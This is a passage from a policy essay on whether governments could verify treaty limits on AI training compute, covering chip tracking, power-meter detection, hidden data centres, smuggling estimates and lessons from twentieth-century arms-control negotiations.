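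Lucid aims to keep the error in its power measurements to 10 percent or less, but a 10 percent error would be too large for the 50,000-chip data centre in the example. The company says its 16-chip system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 chips. It also cites a review by Amodo, which found good progress on algorithms but judged the security of re-running computers, the installation of taps and physical security to be behind schedule. Amodo also reported that independent attacks on re-running systems had not started.

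Funding has been small for such a large engineering problem. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for FlexHEG research and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms more broadly. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI, but this request did not itself create a funded programme.

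Researchers disagree about how long it would take to develop verification methods. Scher and Thiergart say most methods need years of research, although inspectors with enough access could replace some of the technology. Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to design, build and install devices outside the chips with as little as several months of focused work. They conclude that governments cannot reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

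Harack and colleagues reach this conclusion under four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training across small sites with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do, militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and future treaties may have to regulate that work in detail. However, they find only limited prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons. The pessimistic assumptions make their result more persuasive technically, but it also depends on serious effort, which is a political assumption because rivals would have to pay for the equipment, admit inspectors and agree on the tests. The 16-chip pilot suggests that a treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on chip counts, inspectors and intelligence while engineers finished the other methods.

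### Lessons from missiles and nuclear material

Arms-control treaties show that rivals can accept intrusive checks while still distrusting each other. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. For 13 years under that treaty, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

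The New START treaty of 2010 offers a model for counting chips. The United States and Russia exchanged data on their strategic missiles and bombers twice a year, gave each one a unique identifier, and could each conduct up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. They could cover warheads so that inspectors counted them without seeing their design. Each government also relied on its own satellites, which the other had promised not to obstruct. An AI agreement could copy the declarations, identifiers and short-notice inspections. But counting chips would not show inspectors what the chips had computed, whereas they can learn much of what they want to know by counting missiles.

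IAEA safeguards are a closer parallel to checking a training run. Inspectors compare the nuclear material entering a facility with the material leaving it and the material still inside, and investigate any that is missing. Cameras and seals help them track the material between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb. Verifiers could set a similar limit for unexplained chip-hours, but they would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

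The IAEA also learned that accurate checks of declared sites are not enough. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors monitored its declared material, and the agency uncovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors broader access to information and sites in countries that accepted it. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so an international inspectorate for AI would probably need their help too.

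Detecting a violation does not guarantee enforcement, as Iraq's use of chemical weapons had already shown. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month.

These precedents are less encouraging for the United States and China than for other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to open to the IAEA. China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear arsenal under an arms-limitation treaty, though it has accepted inspections of chemical facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an AI agreement might require inspections at sites that both governments consider central to their future power.

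A joint experiment could help before either government accepted that risk. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Washington and Beijing could similarly test monitors on small clusters doing harmless work. Such a test would reveal little about their best models, but it would show whether the equipment worked and whether the governments could resolve false alarms together.

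### What a refusal to accept checks reveals

Accepting checks can signal sincerity, because a government that plans to cheat has more to lose from them, but only if the checks are likely enough to catch cheating. Suppose a government would gain 30 from cheating undetected and lose 70 if caught. With a 10 percent chance of detection, it would still expect to gain 20 by cheating, so it could welcome inspectors and hope to benefit from the trust they created. With a 60 percent chance, it would expect to lose 30, so it would have to abandon its plan or stay out of the agreement.

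A sincere government may still refuse checks because they could expose its secrets. Harack and colleagues consider this the central political challenge for some agreements. The concern is greatest where military and civilian work share the same data centre. The United States has more advanced computing to protect, while China might not want to reveal how far behind it is or which of its domestic chips work well.

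Wrongful accusations are another reason. If an honest government values an agreement at 10 and would lose 70 from punishment, it should refuse to join once it expects more than a one-in-seven chance of being wrongly punished. Doubling the punishment to 140 would lower the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 30 percent to about 18 percent, but it would also lower the honest government's threshold for refusing to one in 14. Stronger penalties can therefore compensate for weak detection only if the checks rarely lead to false accusations.

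Some devices could also give a rival government power over a country's AI industry. A chip that stops working unless its permission is regularly renewed might prevent a secret training run, but it could also let a foreign government shut down legitimate services during a crisis. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger. Devices that only monitor the chips would avoid much of it, although governments would still worry about hidden functions. Companies may also resist expensive monitoring, so Cankaya hopes to keep its cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

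A government trying to interpret a refusal could offer other ways to check the same claim. If Beijing rejected American inspectors because it feared spying, Washington could propose inspectors from a third country or tests inside a sealed room in China. If Washington objected to exposing military work, Beijing could agree to start with civilian data centres and leave the harder sites for later. Accepting one of these alternatives would support the stated reason for refusing. Rejecting all of them would be stronger evidence of bad faith, provided that they resolved the objection and could still detect a violation. An honest government might reject every offer if none was safe, and a cheat might accept one that was too weak to catch anything.

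## Whether cheating could be caught without exposing secrets

A government that refuses checks may be protecting its secrets or its plans to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg think checks on AI cannot work, while Harack and colleagues think engineers could make some of them reliable within five years. Part of this dispute is about facts, namely how much computing power a state could hide, what the state could do with it, and how much a rival would learn while looking for it.

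### How much computing a cheat would need

If each Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its top speed, and the hidden chips never stop working, 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the largest that outsiders had estimated by 2025, would take 10,000 chips four years and 100,000 chips about five months. But 100,000 chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

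| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Whether cheating is practical therefore depends heavily on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that set strict limits on the size of a training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips could reach the lowest limit in three days but would need eight years to reach the highest. A lower limit prevents a greater share of dangerous work, but verifiers would have to find much smaller groups of chips to enforce it.

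### How much a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips, as long as nobody tries to hide them. They base this on a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite pictures. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one.

If a state deliberately conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, although they think hiding a number near the top of that range would be difficult. According to the table, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take four years with 10,000 chips and five months with 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on one study and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites.

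Searchers would also need to learn who uses each site they find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI maps the largest sites from satellite pictures and permits, but warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it.

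Supporters of verification can point to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about Plan A, which says that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Epoch AI's map covers sites with only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites and used public sources, whereas governments that signed an agreement would have to declare their sites. But the remaining 1 percent would be about 200,000 chips.

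Ownership records account for most of the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Chip smuggling gives some evidence of how well a determined government can track chips that another country wants. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power smugglers took to China despite American export controls, and compares that estimate with two others.

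| Source | What it estimates | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Total smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Total smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not independent, because both later ones build on the work of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS relied partly on press reports, and its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* reports that six news outlets found evidence of large-scale smuggling. The allegations in Epoch AI's own database, most of them untested in court, add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents.

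Epoch AI got from 300,000 to its central figure by guessing that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling. It based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent.

The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips and could declare them under an agreement, but Washington would have difficulty checking the declaration. If Beijing declared 300,000 smuggled chips but had 660,000, American records would not reveal the difference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes similarly wide uncertainty about China's total compute and recommends that cloud companies identify their customers.

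Beijing would have a comparable problem with secret American computing. The White House approved a classified request for $9 billion of advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). In the largest smuggling case in Epoch AI's database, servers with the computing power of about 141,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion. At that price, $9 billion would buy the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China.

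Plan A estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Of today's 20.2 million chips, that would be 20,000 to 280,000. The estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before a deal and that the United States enforces its policies competently. Plan A's authors say that they disagreed among themselves about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

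A hidden stock of chips would be most dangerous at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock can't grow. But each year without such tracking adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.

The danger from hidden chips also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared ones. That is plausible under Plan A, which lets declared projects continue, but not under a ban that stops them. If every declared laboratory had stopped at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a covert project with 100,000 chips could match the leaders in five months and then pass them.

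### Why a limit weakens with time

Suppose that each year, better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given ability. After four years, a government that had capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP would have to lower the cap to about 6 × 10^24 to prevent the same abilities. 10,000 hidden chips, which would have needed 290 days to reach the old cap, could reach the new one in 18.

Governments could try to slow this by also restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including some for finding covert projects. It ranks them using informal judgments of cost and benefit, so the ranking suggests which methods to test first but doesn't establish that they work.

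Distributed training weakens the assumption that a large run needs one large site. Import AI (2025) described research at Google DeepMind that let training across separate data centres use the connections between them about 100 times more efficiently. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so governments might have to monitor sites half as big as those that satellites can reliably find. There is still little public evidence about how well distributed training works at frontier scale, and if it made a run ten times slower, a five-month project would take about four years.

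Running existing models can also help build better ones. IFP's *The H20 Problem* explains that developers use chips designed for running models to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. China imported H20s worth about 220,000 H100-equivalents before Washington restricted them in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A cap that counted only conventional training would miss much of this data generation and reinforcement learning. The company in the 50,000-chip data centre example said it used 85 million of its 108 million chip-hours to answer users' requests, so verifiers who ignored such requests would not examine almost four-fifths of the site's capacity.

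Cankaya doubts it would be enough to check totals, such as the FLOP in a training run or the share of computing used for training. Verifiers would need to know more about the work itself.

A cheater who starts with someone else's model needs far less computing power. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the weights may fill terabytes, but that a person with unrestricted access can copy them trivially. An openly released model does not have to be stolen. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, which 100 H100s could reach in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing outwardly distinctive about a site of that size.

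Some limits would still be useful. Further training on 100 chips may add little to a model, and a cheat would need many more chips to run a powerful model at scale. But verifiers can be much more confident of detecting a new training run of 10^27 FLOP than small improvements to existing models.

### The trade-off between catching cheats and protecting secrets

Verifiers could compensate for some of this by looking more closely. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why governments may not let them. Monitoring has to show enough to prove that a state is complying, "but not so much as to threaten its security" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both requirements. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare.

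In 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraqi security sites, American officials acknowledged that spies had worked under cover of the UN inspections in Iraq that followed the 1991 Gulf War. Even a government that was not cheating might reasonably have feared those inspectors.

As in the earlier example, suppose a cheat would gain 30 if undetected and lose 70 if caught, so checks must catch more than 30 percent of cheating to deter it. Suppose also that an honest government values the agreement at 10. It will refuse any checks that would harm it by more than that.

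| Access | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost to an honest government |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and declarations | 10 percent | 1 |
| Chip counts and power meters | 35 percent | 6 |
| Full access to code, data and staff | 60 percent | 14 |

Only the middle level of verification, chip counts and power meters, works, because satellites and declarations would not deter the cheating government and the honest government would refuse full access. If chip counts and power meters caught only 20 percent of cheating, or left the honest government with a loss of 12, no agreement would work, even between two governments that both wanted one.

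In a 2023 article on dual-use technology, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain when the middle level is likely to disappear. One factor is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses. When they can't, inspectors have to look more closely, so in the table they would catch less cheating at each level of access. The other factor is how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. When it is widely integrated, each level of access exposes more information that has nothing to do with the agreement.

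AI does badly on both counts, and *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But it makes an exception for superintelligence, where it argues that the trade-off need not be ideal. It argues more broadly that a race to superintelligence would defeat the purposes of the governments taking part. If leaders believed this, an honest government might value an agreement at 20 and accept even full access. A government tempted to cheat but afraid of its own project might expect to gain only 7, so a 10 percent chance of detection would deter it. The exception depends on leaders having that fear, and the evidence that they do is mixed in both capitals.

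### What inspectors might learn

A copied model works as well as the original, so a rival that stole the weights would get the result of a training run without the chips, the time or most of the cost.

A model's weights are easier to guard than the methods used to train it, because the weights are a much larger amount of data. Suppose hidden equipment could send 1,000 bits a second out of a sealed room. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak. A one-page description of a new training technique would take about 20 seconds. Restrictions on data leaving the room could therefore protect the weights well but do very little to protect the developer's ideas.

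Customer data belong to people who are not parties to the agreement. The records verifiers would want to sample might include a hospital's questions about patients or a foreign ministry's draft letters, and the customers could be in other countries. Even a small random sample could contain something damaging. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A would keep data centres that serve customers private and publish what happens in those that train frontier models. That would protect customers, but verifiers would have to be sure which kind of data centre they were looking at.

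Military workloads are the hardest case. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American non-profit SCSP, links China's data centres and AI models to its military ambitions. Strider sells this kind of intelligence and has reason to stress the danger, but some overlap between commercial and military computing would not be surprising. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* finds from procurement documents that the Chinese military buys both American chips and models trained on American compute. American spy agencies buy their chips from the same company that supplies commercial laboratories.

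Exempting military sites would protect these secrets, but it could defeat the agreement. An exempt site with 100,000 chips could complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in five months without anyone checking it. Governments might agree to exempt only a limited number of chips, which inspectors could count from outside the computer rooms. Ten thousand exempt chips could still complete a 10^26 FLOP run in under ten months, so the exemption might have to be smaller than either military wanted.

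Even basic facts about a site can help an attacker. An attempted attack on one component of an American data centre could have shut down the whole site for months, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The story comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), whose authors heard it from officials and operators, so the two count as one source. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states should consider sabotage, and a rival that had done so could use a complete declaration of sites and equipment to choose targets.

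### Checks that reveal less

One way around the trade-off is to measure something that matters for compliance but reveals little about the work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a power meter can reveal training at a site whose operator claims it only answers users' requests. The method looks for the rhythm in which chips draw power when they train a model in step with each other. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The method withstood most attempts at concealment, and the few that hampered it made training slower or less efficient.

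These results are for single five-minute windows, with a false alarm in one window out of 100. A day has 288 windows, so an honest site would produce about three false alarms a day. A disguised training run that triggered an alarm in only 5 percent of windows would produce about 14 a day. Verifiers could notice that difference within days, provided the windows are reasonably independent. But the method covers only synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, and a site's permitted work would have to be mostly running models.

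A power meter would still disclose how busy the site is, which puts it near the middle level in the invented table.

A jointly trusted data centre that released only "pass" or "fail" would protect a great deal of secret information, but only if the parties agreed on the questions beforehand. A verifier free to choose its own questions could use 20 yes-or-no answers to pick out one possibility from about a million. The parties would also have to limit how often the verifier could ask and make sure that a "fail" did not itself reveal a secret.

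Nuclear weapons inspectors have worked on the same problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds strong similarities, since both kinds of treaty have to protect sensitive information, resist well-resourced cheats and account for dual-use items across a whole country. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to confirm a few facts about a warhead component while hiding everything else, but they never put it into regular use. The report also argues that governments would accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI a lower priority, which is probably less true after the accidents of 2026.

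Cryptography might eventually remove the need to trust a computer. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves a statement about a computation without revealing the data behind it. Producing such a proof now takes vastly more computing than the computation itself, but verifiers could ask for proofs of only a tiny random sample of the work.

A more radical answer is to have fewer secrets. Under Plan A, frontier developers would publish their architectures and training methods, so inspectors could no longer steal them. But a hidden project could use the published methods too, and would then lack only chips. If American laboratories have better methods, the United States would give up more than China, which is one reason it might refuse.

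AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the strongest claim for existing methods, that inspections of whole laboratories already make a slowdown technically possible and only political will is missing. The claim is persuasive about detection, because inspectors with that much access would not need chips with special security features or years of research. But such inspections are in the bottom row of the invented table, where access is most effective and exposes the most secrets. Coe and Vaynman would say that political will is missing partly because the inspectors would see so much.

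### Who would trust the equipment

Any check that hides its evidence from people must have a machine examine it, so both sides have to trust the machine and whoever made it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Chinese regulators have accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips, and *America's Superintelligence Project* records similar American fears about Chinese-made parts in data centres.

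The problem is somewhat easier, though, because the two governments need different assurances. The host wants to be sure that no secrets get out, and the visitors want to be sure that the result is true. If Chinese verifiers brought their own computer to an American site, they could trust its result, and the Americans could control every cable and person leaving the room. The Americans would then worry mainly about small leaks, which the one-page training technique could help with. If the host supplied the computer instead, its secrets would be safe, but the visitors would need some way to check that the result was true.

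Baker and colleagues suggest two steps to build confidence in shared equipment. Engineers could publish the designs of the security components for both governments to study, then scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the design. Baker and colleagues list both steps as open problems, and they expect cheaters to be able to defeat the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

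If both governments took apart 100 monitoring devices chosen at random from 1,000, they would probably discover sabotage that affected a tenth of all the devices, but they would have only a 10 percent chance of picking a single altered one. No one device should therefore be able to expose everything or clear everyone.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification would then cost 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. They are advocates, and engineers have not finished designing the equipment. But even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with what the companies spend on chips.

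### Trials that could settle the dispute

Governments could reduce some of this uncertainty by testing the methods against people who were trying to defeat them. To test methods of finding hidden sites, a neutral body could draw up a secret list of existing data centres of different sizes and ask separate teams to find them with satellites, power records and public documents. It would have to count both the data centres the teams missed and the ordinary buildings they mistook for data centres. A longer list would give a more reliable estimate, because a team that found all 20 sites on a list could still have a true failure rate as high as one in seven.

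Such a search would provide much better evidence than the single study behind the 10,000-chip figure, but it would not show how well a state could conceal a site built to be hidden. Intelligence agencies know more about that but would be reluctant to reveal what they can find. Each government could run its own search in secret and use the results to decide what limit it could safely accept.

Joint trials would suit known sites better. The two governments could set up a small cluster in a third country and run harmless models on it. One team would mix permitted work with forbidden training, and a second would try to detect the training using only the instruments a treaty would allow. A third would try to extract a secret the organisers had planted in the system. American and Chinese teams would take turns in each role.

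Most current tests measure only how often a method catches cheating. This trial would also measure how often the method accuses an honest operator and how much secret information it reveals, which would directly test the Coe and Vaynman trade-off. If the teams caught most of the forbidden runs and none recovered the planted secret, people who say verification would expose everything would have to explain why a larger site would be different. If every method that caught the runs also leaked the secret, supporters of verification would have to choose between asking for more access and settling for a weaker agreement.

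The governments would need to set the passing scores before the trial, or each could dismiss an unwelcome result. They would also have to repeat the trial, because a losing team would come back with better methods and new chips could behave differently from the old ones. A government might also hold back its best techniques for cheating or spying to use later, so a failed check would be more informative than a successful one. To reduce this problem, the organisers could offer large rewards to independent researchers in both countries who defeated the checks, because those researchers would have less reason than a spy agency to keep a flaw secret.

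## Whether past negotiators could tell sincere offers from bluffs

A government that receives an offer on AI before such trials are finished will have to judge it on less evidence. Governments in the last century often judged arms proposals this way, and archives and defectors have since revealed some of what the proposers intended. Four well-known cases had very different results. Japan judged an American offer correctly within weeks. Western governments took years to believe a sincere Soviet leader, took years to confirm a Soviet fraud, and never properly tested a Soviet offer that historians still argue about.

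### Hughes's battleships

On 12 November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battle cruisers, half of them unfinished. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out the plan ship by ship. Britain would give up 23 ships and Japan 17, and none of the three countries would start a new one for ten years. The United States would then have 18, Britain 22 and Japan 10.

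Hughes stressed that his government had already spent over $330 million on the unfinished ships. That money was gone either way, so the real sacrifice was the fleet the United States would otherwise have had. Even that sacrifice was probably smaller than it looked, because Congress was growing reluctant to pay for the rest of the programme. Still, a scrapped hull would take years to replace.

Under the plan, each government would tell the others when it laid a keel, how much the ship would displace and when it scrapped an old one, but no inspectors would check. These reports were enough for battleships, which took years to build in yards that foreign naval attachés could watch. The plan set no limit on naval aircraft, because commercial aircraft were too easy to convert to military use.

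Japan tested the offer by bargaining. It asked for a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one, instead of the proposed 60 percent, and wanted to keep its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*. It also wanted a freeze on fortifications in the western Pacific. Washington refused the 70 percent but let Japan keep the *Mutsu* and agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines. An American government planning to fight Japan would have wanted stronger bases there, so this concession was better evidence of American aims than Hughes's speech.

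The Americans had a better source in a codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley, which deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 of the delegations' messages, according to the U.S. Army. In one cable, which Yardley published in 1931, Tokyo authorised its delegates to accept 60 percent if they had to, provided the Pacific bases stayed as they were. Tokyo had put its minimum terms in writing, though Iklé and Leites doubted that a spy would find such terms settled. The cable was good evidence that Japan wanted an agreement, and it also helped Hughes hold out for the lower figure.

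Japan's delegates said they wanted to escape "the burden of defense that stifles our industry", as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts. They could have said this without meaning it, but other governments could check the burden, since the navy was taking almost a third of Japan's budget. Japanese records later confirmed that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought his country could not win a building race, and showed that his chief naval adviser bitterly opposed the treaty. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, which R Street treats as a warning against signing such treaties. But Japan had not yet made that decision in 1921, so its cables from that year could not have revealed it.

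### Stalin's offer of a united Germany

On 10 March 1952 the Soviet Union proposed to reunite Germany as a neutral state. Under the Soviet Foreign Ministry's *Soviet Draft of a German Peace Treaty* (1952), foreign troops would leave within a year of the treaty taking effect. Germany could have its own army but could not join an alliance against any country it had fought in the war. West Germany was then about to join a planned western European army, the European Defence Community. The Soviet government would have made its offer at that moment whether it sincerely feared German rearmament or only wanted to cause delay.

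Four days later two State Department planners wrote a memo on how to find out. Scammon and Tufts (1952), in *Memorandum von Richard. M. Scammon und Robert W. Tufts für Paul Nitze*, listed five possible motives, ranging from a real wish for a settlement to a plan for endless talks like those then under way in Korea. They added that the Soviet leaders might not yet have chosen among these motives, and that their choice would depend partly on the Western reply. If so, there was not yet an answer to whether the offer was sincere.

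Scammon and Tufts thought a flat rejection might suit Moscow, and a request for clarification would lead to the long negotiations they wanted to avoid. They recommended a counter-proposal precise enough to "call the Soviet hand". Under it, all of Germany would vote on 16 November, supervised by the four occupying powers. From 1 April, each power would guarantee in its own zone the freedoms of speech, assembly and party activity that the Soviet draft had promised. If any power failed to do this, the others would be released from the plan. Scammon and Tufts put the chance of a settlement at no more than one in ten, but insisted on terms that Washington could accept if Moscow agreed.

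By April officials had a faster test. *Aufzeichnung von Louis H. Pollak über eine Besprechung* (Pollak, 1952) records their proposal that all parties start campaigning across Germany on an agreed date, with open borders and loudspeaker vans. The officials expected to know within days, perhaps hours, whether Moscow was serious. They would watch how the Soviet zone treated the Social Democrats, whose appeal to East German workers they thought Moscow feared most. It would take longer to learn whether the authorities were punishing East Germans who joined in.

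The Western governments never tried either plan. The American Embassy in Moscow's *Western Powers' Reply* (1952) asked the Soviet government to admit a United Nations commission that would judge whether free elections were possible. It also insisted that a united Germany be free to choose its own associations before and after a peace treaty. The Spectator (1952) expected the Soviet answer on elections to show clearly whether the note was serious. But even a sincere Soviet government might have refused, because it would have wanted German neutrality in return for giving up East Germany, and the demand for free association ruled that out.

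A hypothetical calculation illustrates this weakness. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the offer was sincere, and that a bluffing Soviet government would refuse any serious test 98 percent of the time. If a sincere government would refuse the Western terms 80 percent of the time, a refusal lowers the chance of sincerity only to about 8 percent. Now suppose the West had accepted neutrality and asked only for free campaigning, which a sincere government would refuse 30 percent of the time. A refusal would then have lowered the chance to about 3 percent, and an acceptance would have raised it to about 80 percent.

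Moscow refused the UN commission, but its second note, on 9 April, seemed to leave room for free elections. The American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, now wanted four-power talks to make the Soviets reveal their intentions. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, objected. In March, Adenauer had suggested questions to bring out Soviet intentions, as Hays (1952) reported in *The Acting United States High Commissioner for Germany (Hays) to the Department*. But in May, McCloy (1952) reported in *Three Telegrams from U.S. High Commissioner John McCloy to Secretary of State* that Adenauer feared that his cabinet would not let him sign the Western agreements until a meeting had shown whether Moscow was sincere, and that Moscow might concede enough to justify long negotiations.

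The Western powers did not want to test the Soviet offer, partly because it might have proved sincere. The historian Rolf Steininger thinks they came to believe that the note was meant seriously but considered a neutral, united Germany too dangerous. In *Rezension Peter Ruggenthaler (Hrsg.), Stalins großer Bluff*, he concludes that they threw away the chance to find out whether the offer was genuine.

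Soviet archives have not settled whether Stalin's 1952 note on German reunification was sincere. Ruggenthaler (2012), in *Neutrality for Germany or Stabilizing the Eastern Bloc*, calls it a propaganda manoeuvre and finds that Stalin had decided to absorb East Germany before the West replied. Part of his evidence is a remark by the deputy foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the note would complicate matters for the Western powers and Bonn. Steininger answers that this is too much to conclude from half a sentence, since a sincere offer would also have complicated matters. Wilfried Loth, who has worked on the same Foreign Ministry files, believes Stalin wanted what he proposed. Aleksei Filitov, a Russian historian, doubts this but still thinks the West made a cardinal mistake by not negotiating.

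The archives show that Soviet spies were well placed in the French foreign ministry and had good sources in the British one. The Soviet foreign minister took up the idea of neutrality after he became convinced that the West would reject it. A government can safely make a very generous offer if it knows its rival will refuse.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty allowed work on germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a laboratory's equipment might not show whether the laboratory was breaking the rules.

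Western governments did not test the Soviet promise to give up biological weapons. They knew they could not verify it, but they thought such weapons had little military value, and Richard Nixon had already renounced the American ones in 1969. Their main mistake was underestimating how much Soviet sincerity mattered.

Soviet leaders soon set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this explanation plausible. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

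Soviet officials misjudged the Americans too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the American programme had only become more secret. The United States had in fact made a major sacrifice by destroying its stocks, but this did not reassure the Soviets because they could not check it.

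### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing. Its officials noted that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and they remembered that it had ended an earlier moratorium in 1961 with a large series prepared in secret. Gorbachev extended the pause several times but could end it at any time, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

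Admitting foreign monitors was a clearer break with the past, because earlier Soviet leaders had treated such visits as spying. In July 1986 American seismologists, working for a private environmental group by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, began setting up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Their readings could help confirm that no tests were taking place there, but could not show why Gorbachev had stopped testing.

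In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many in the West dismissed this as propaganda. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton cite evidence that Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, took it seriously but met strong resistance from their own government and NATO allies. They describe the missile treaty of December 1987 as all that Moscow could salvage from the plan.

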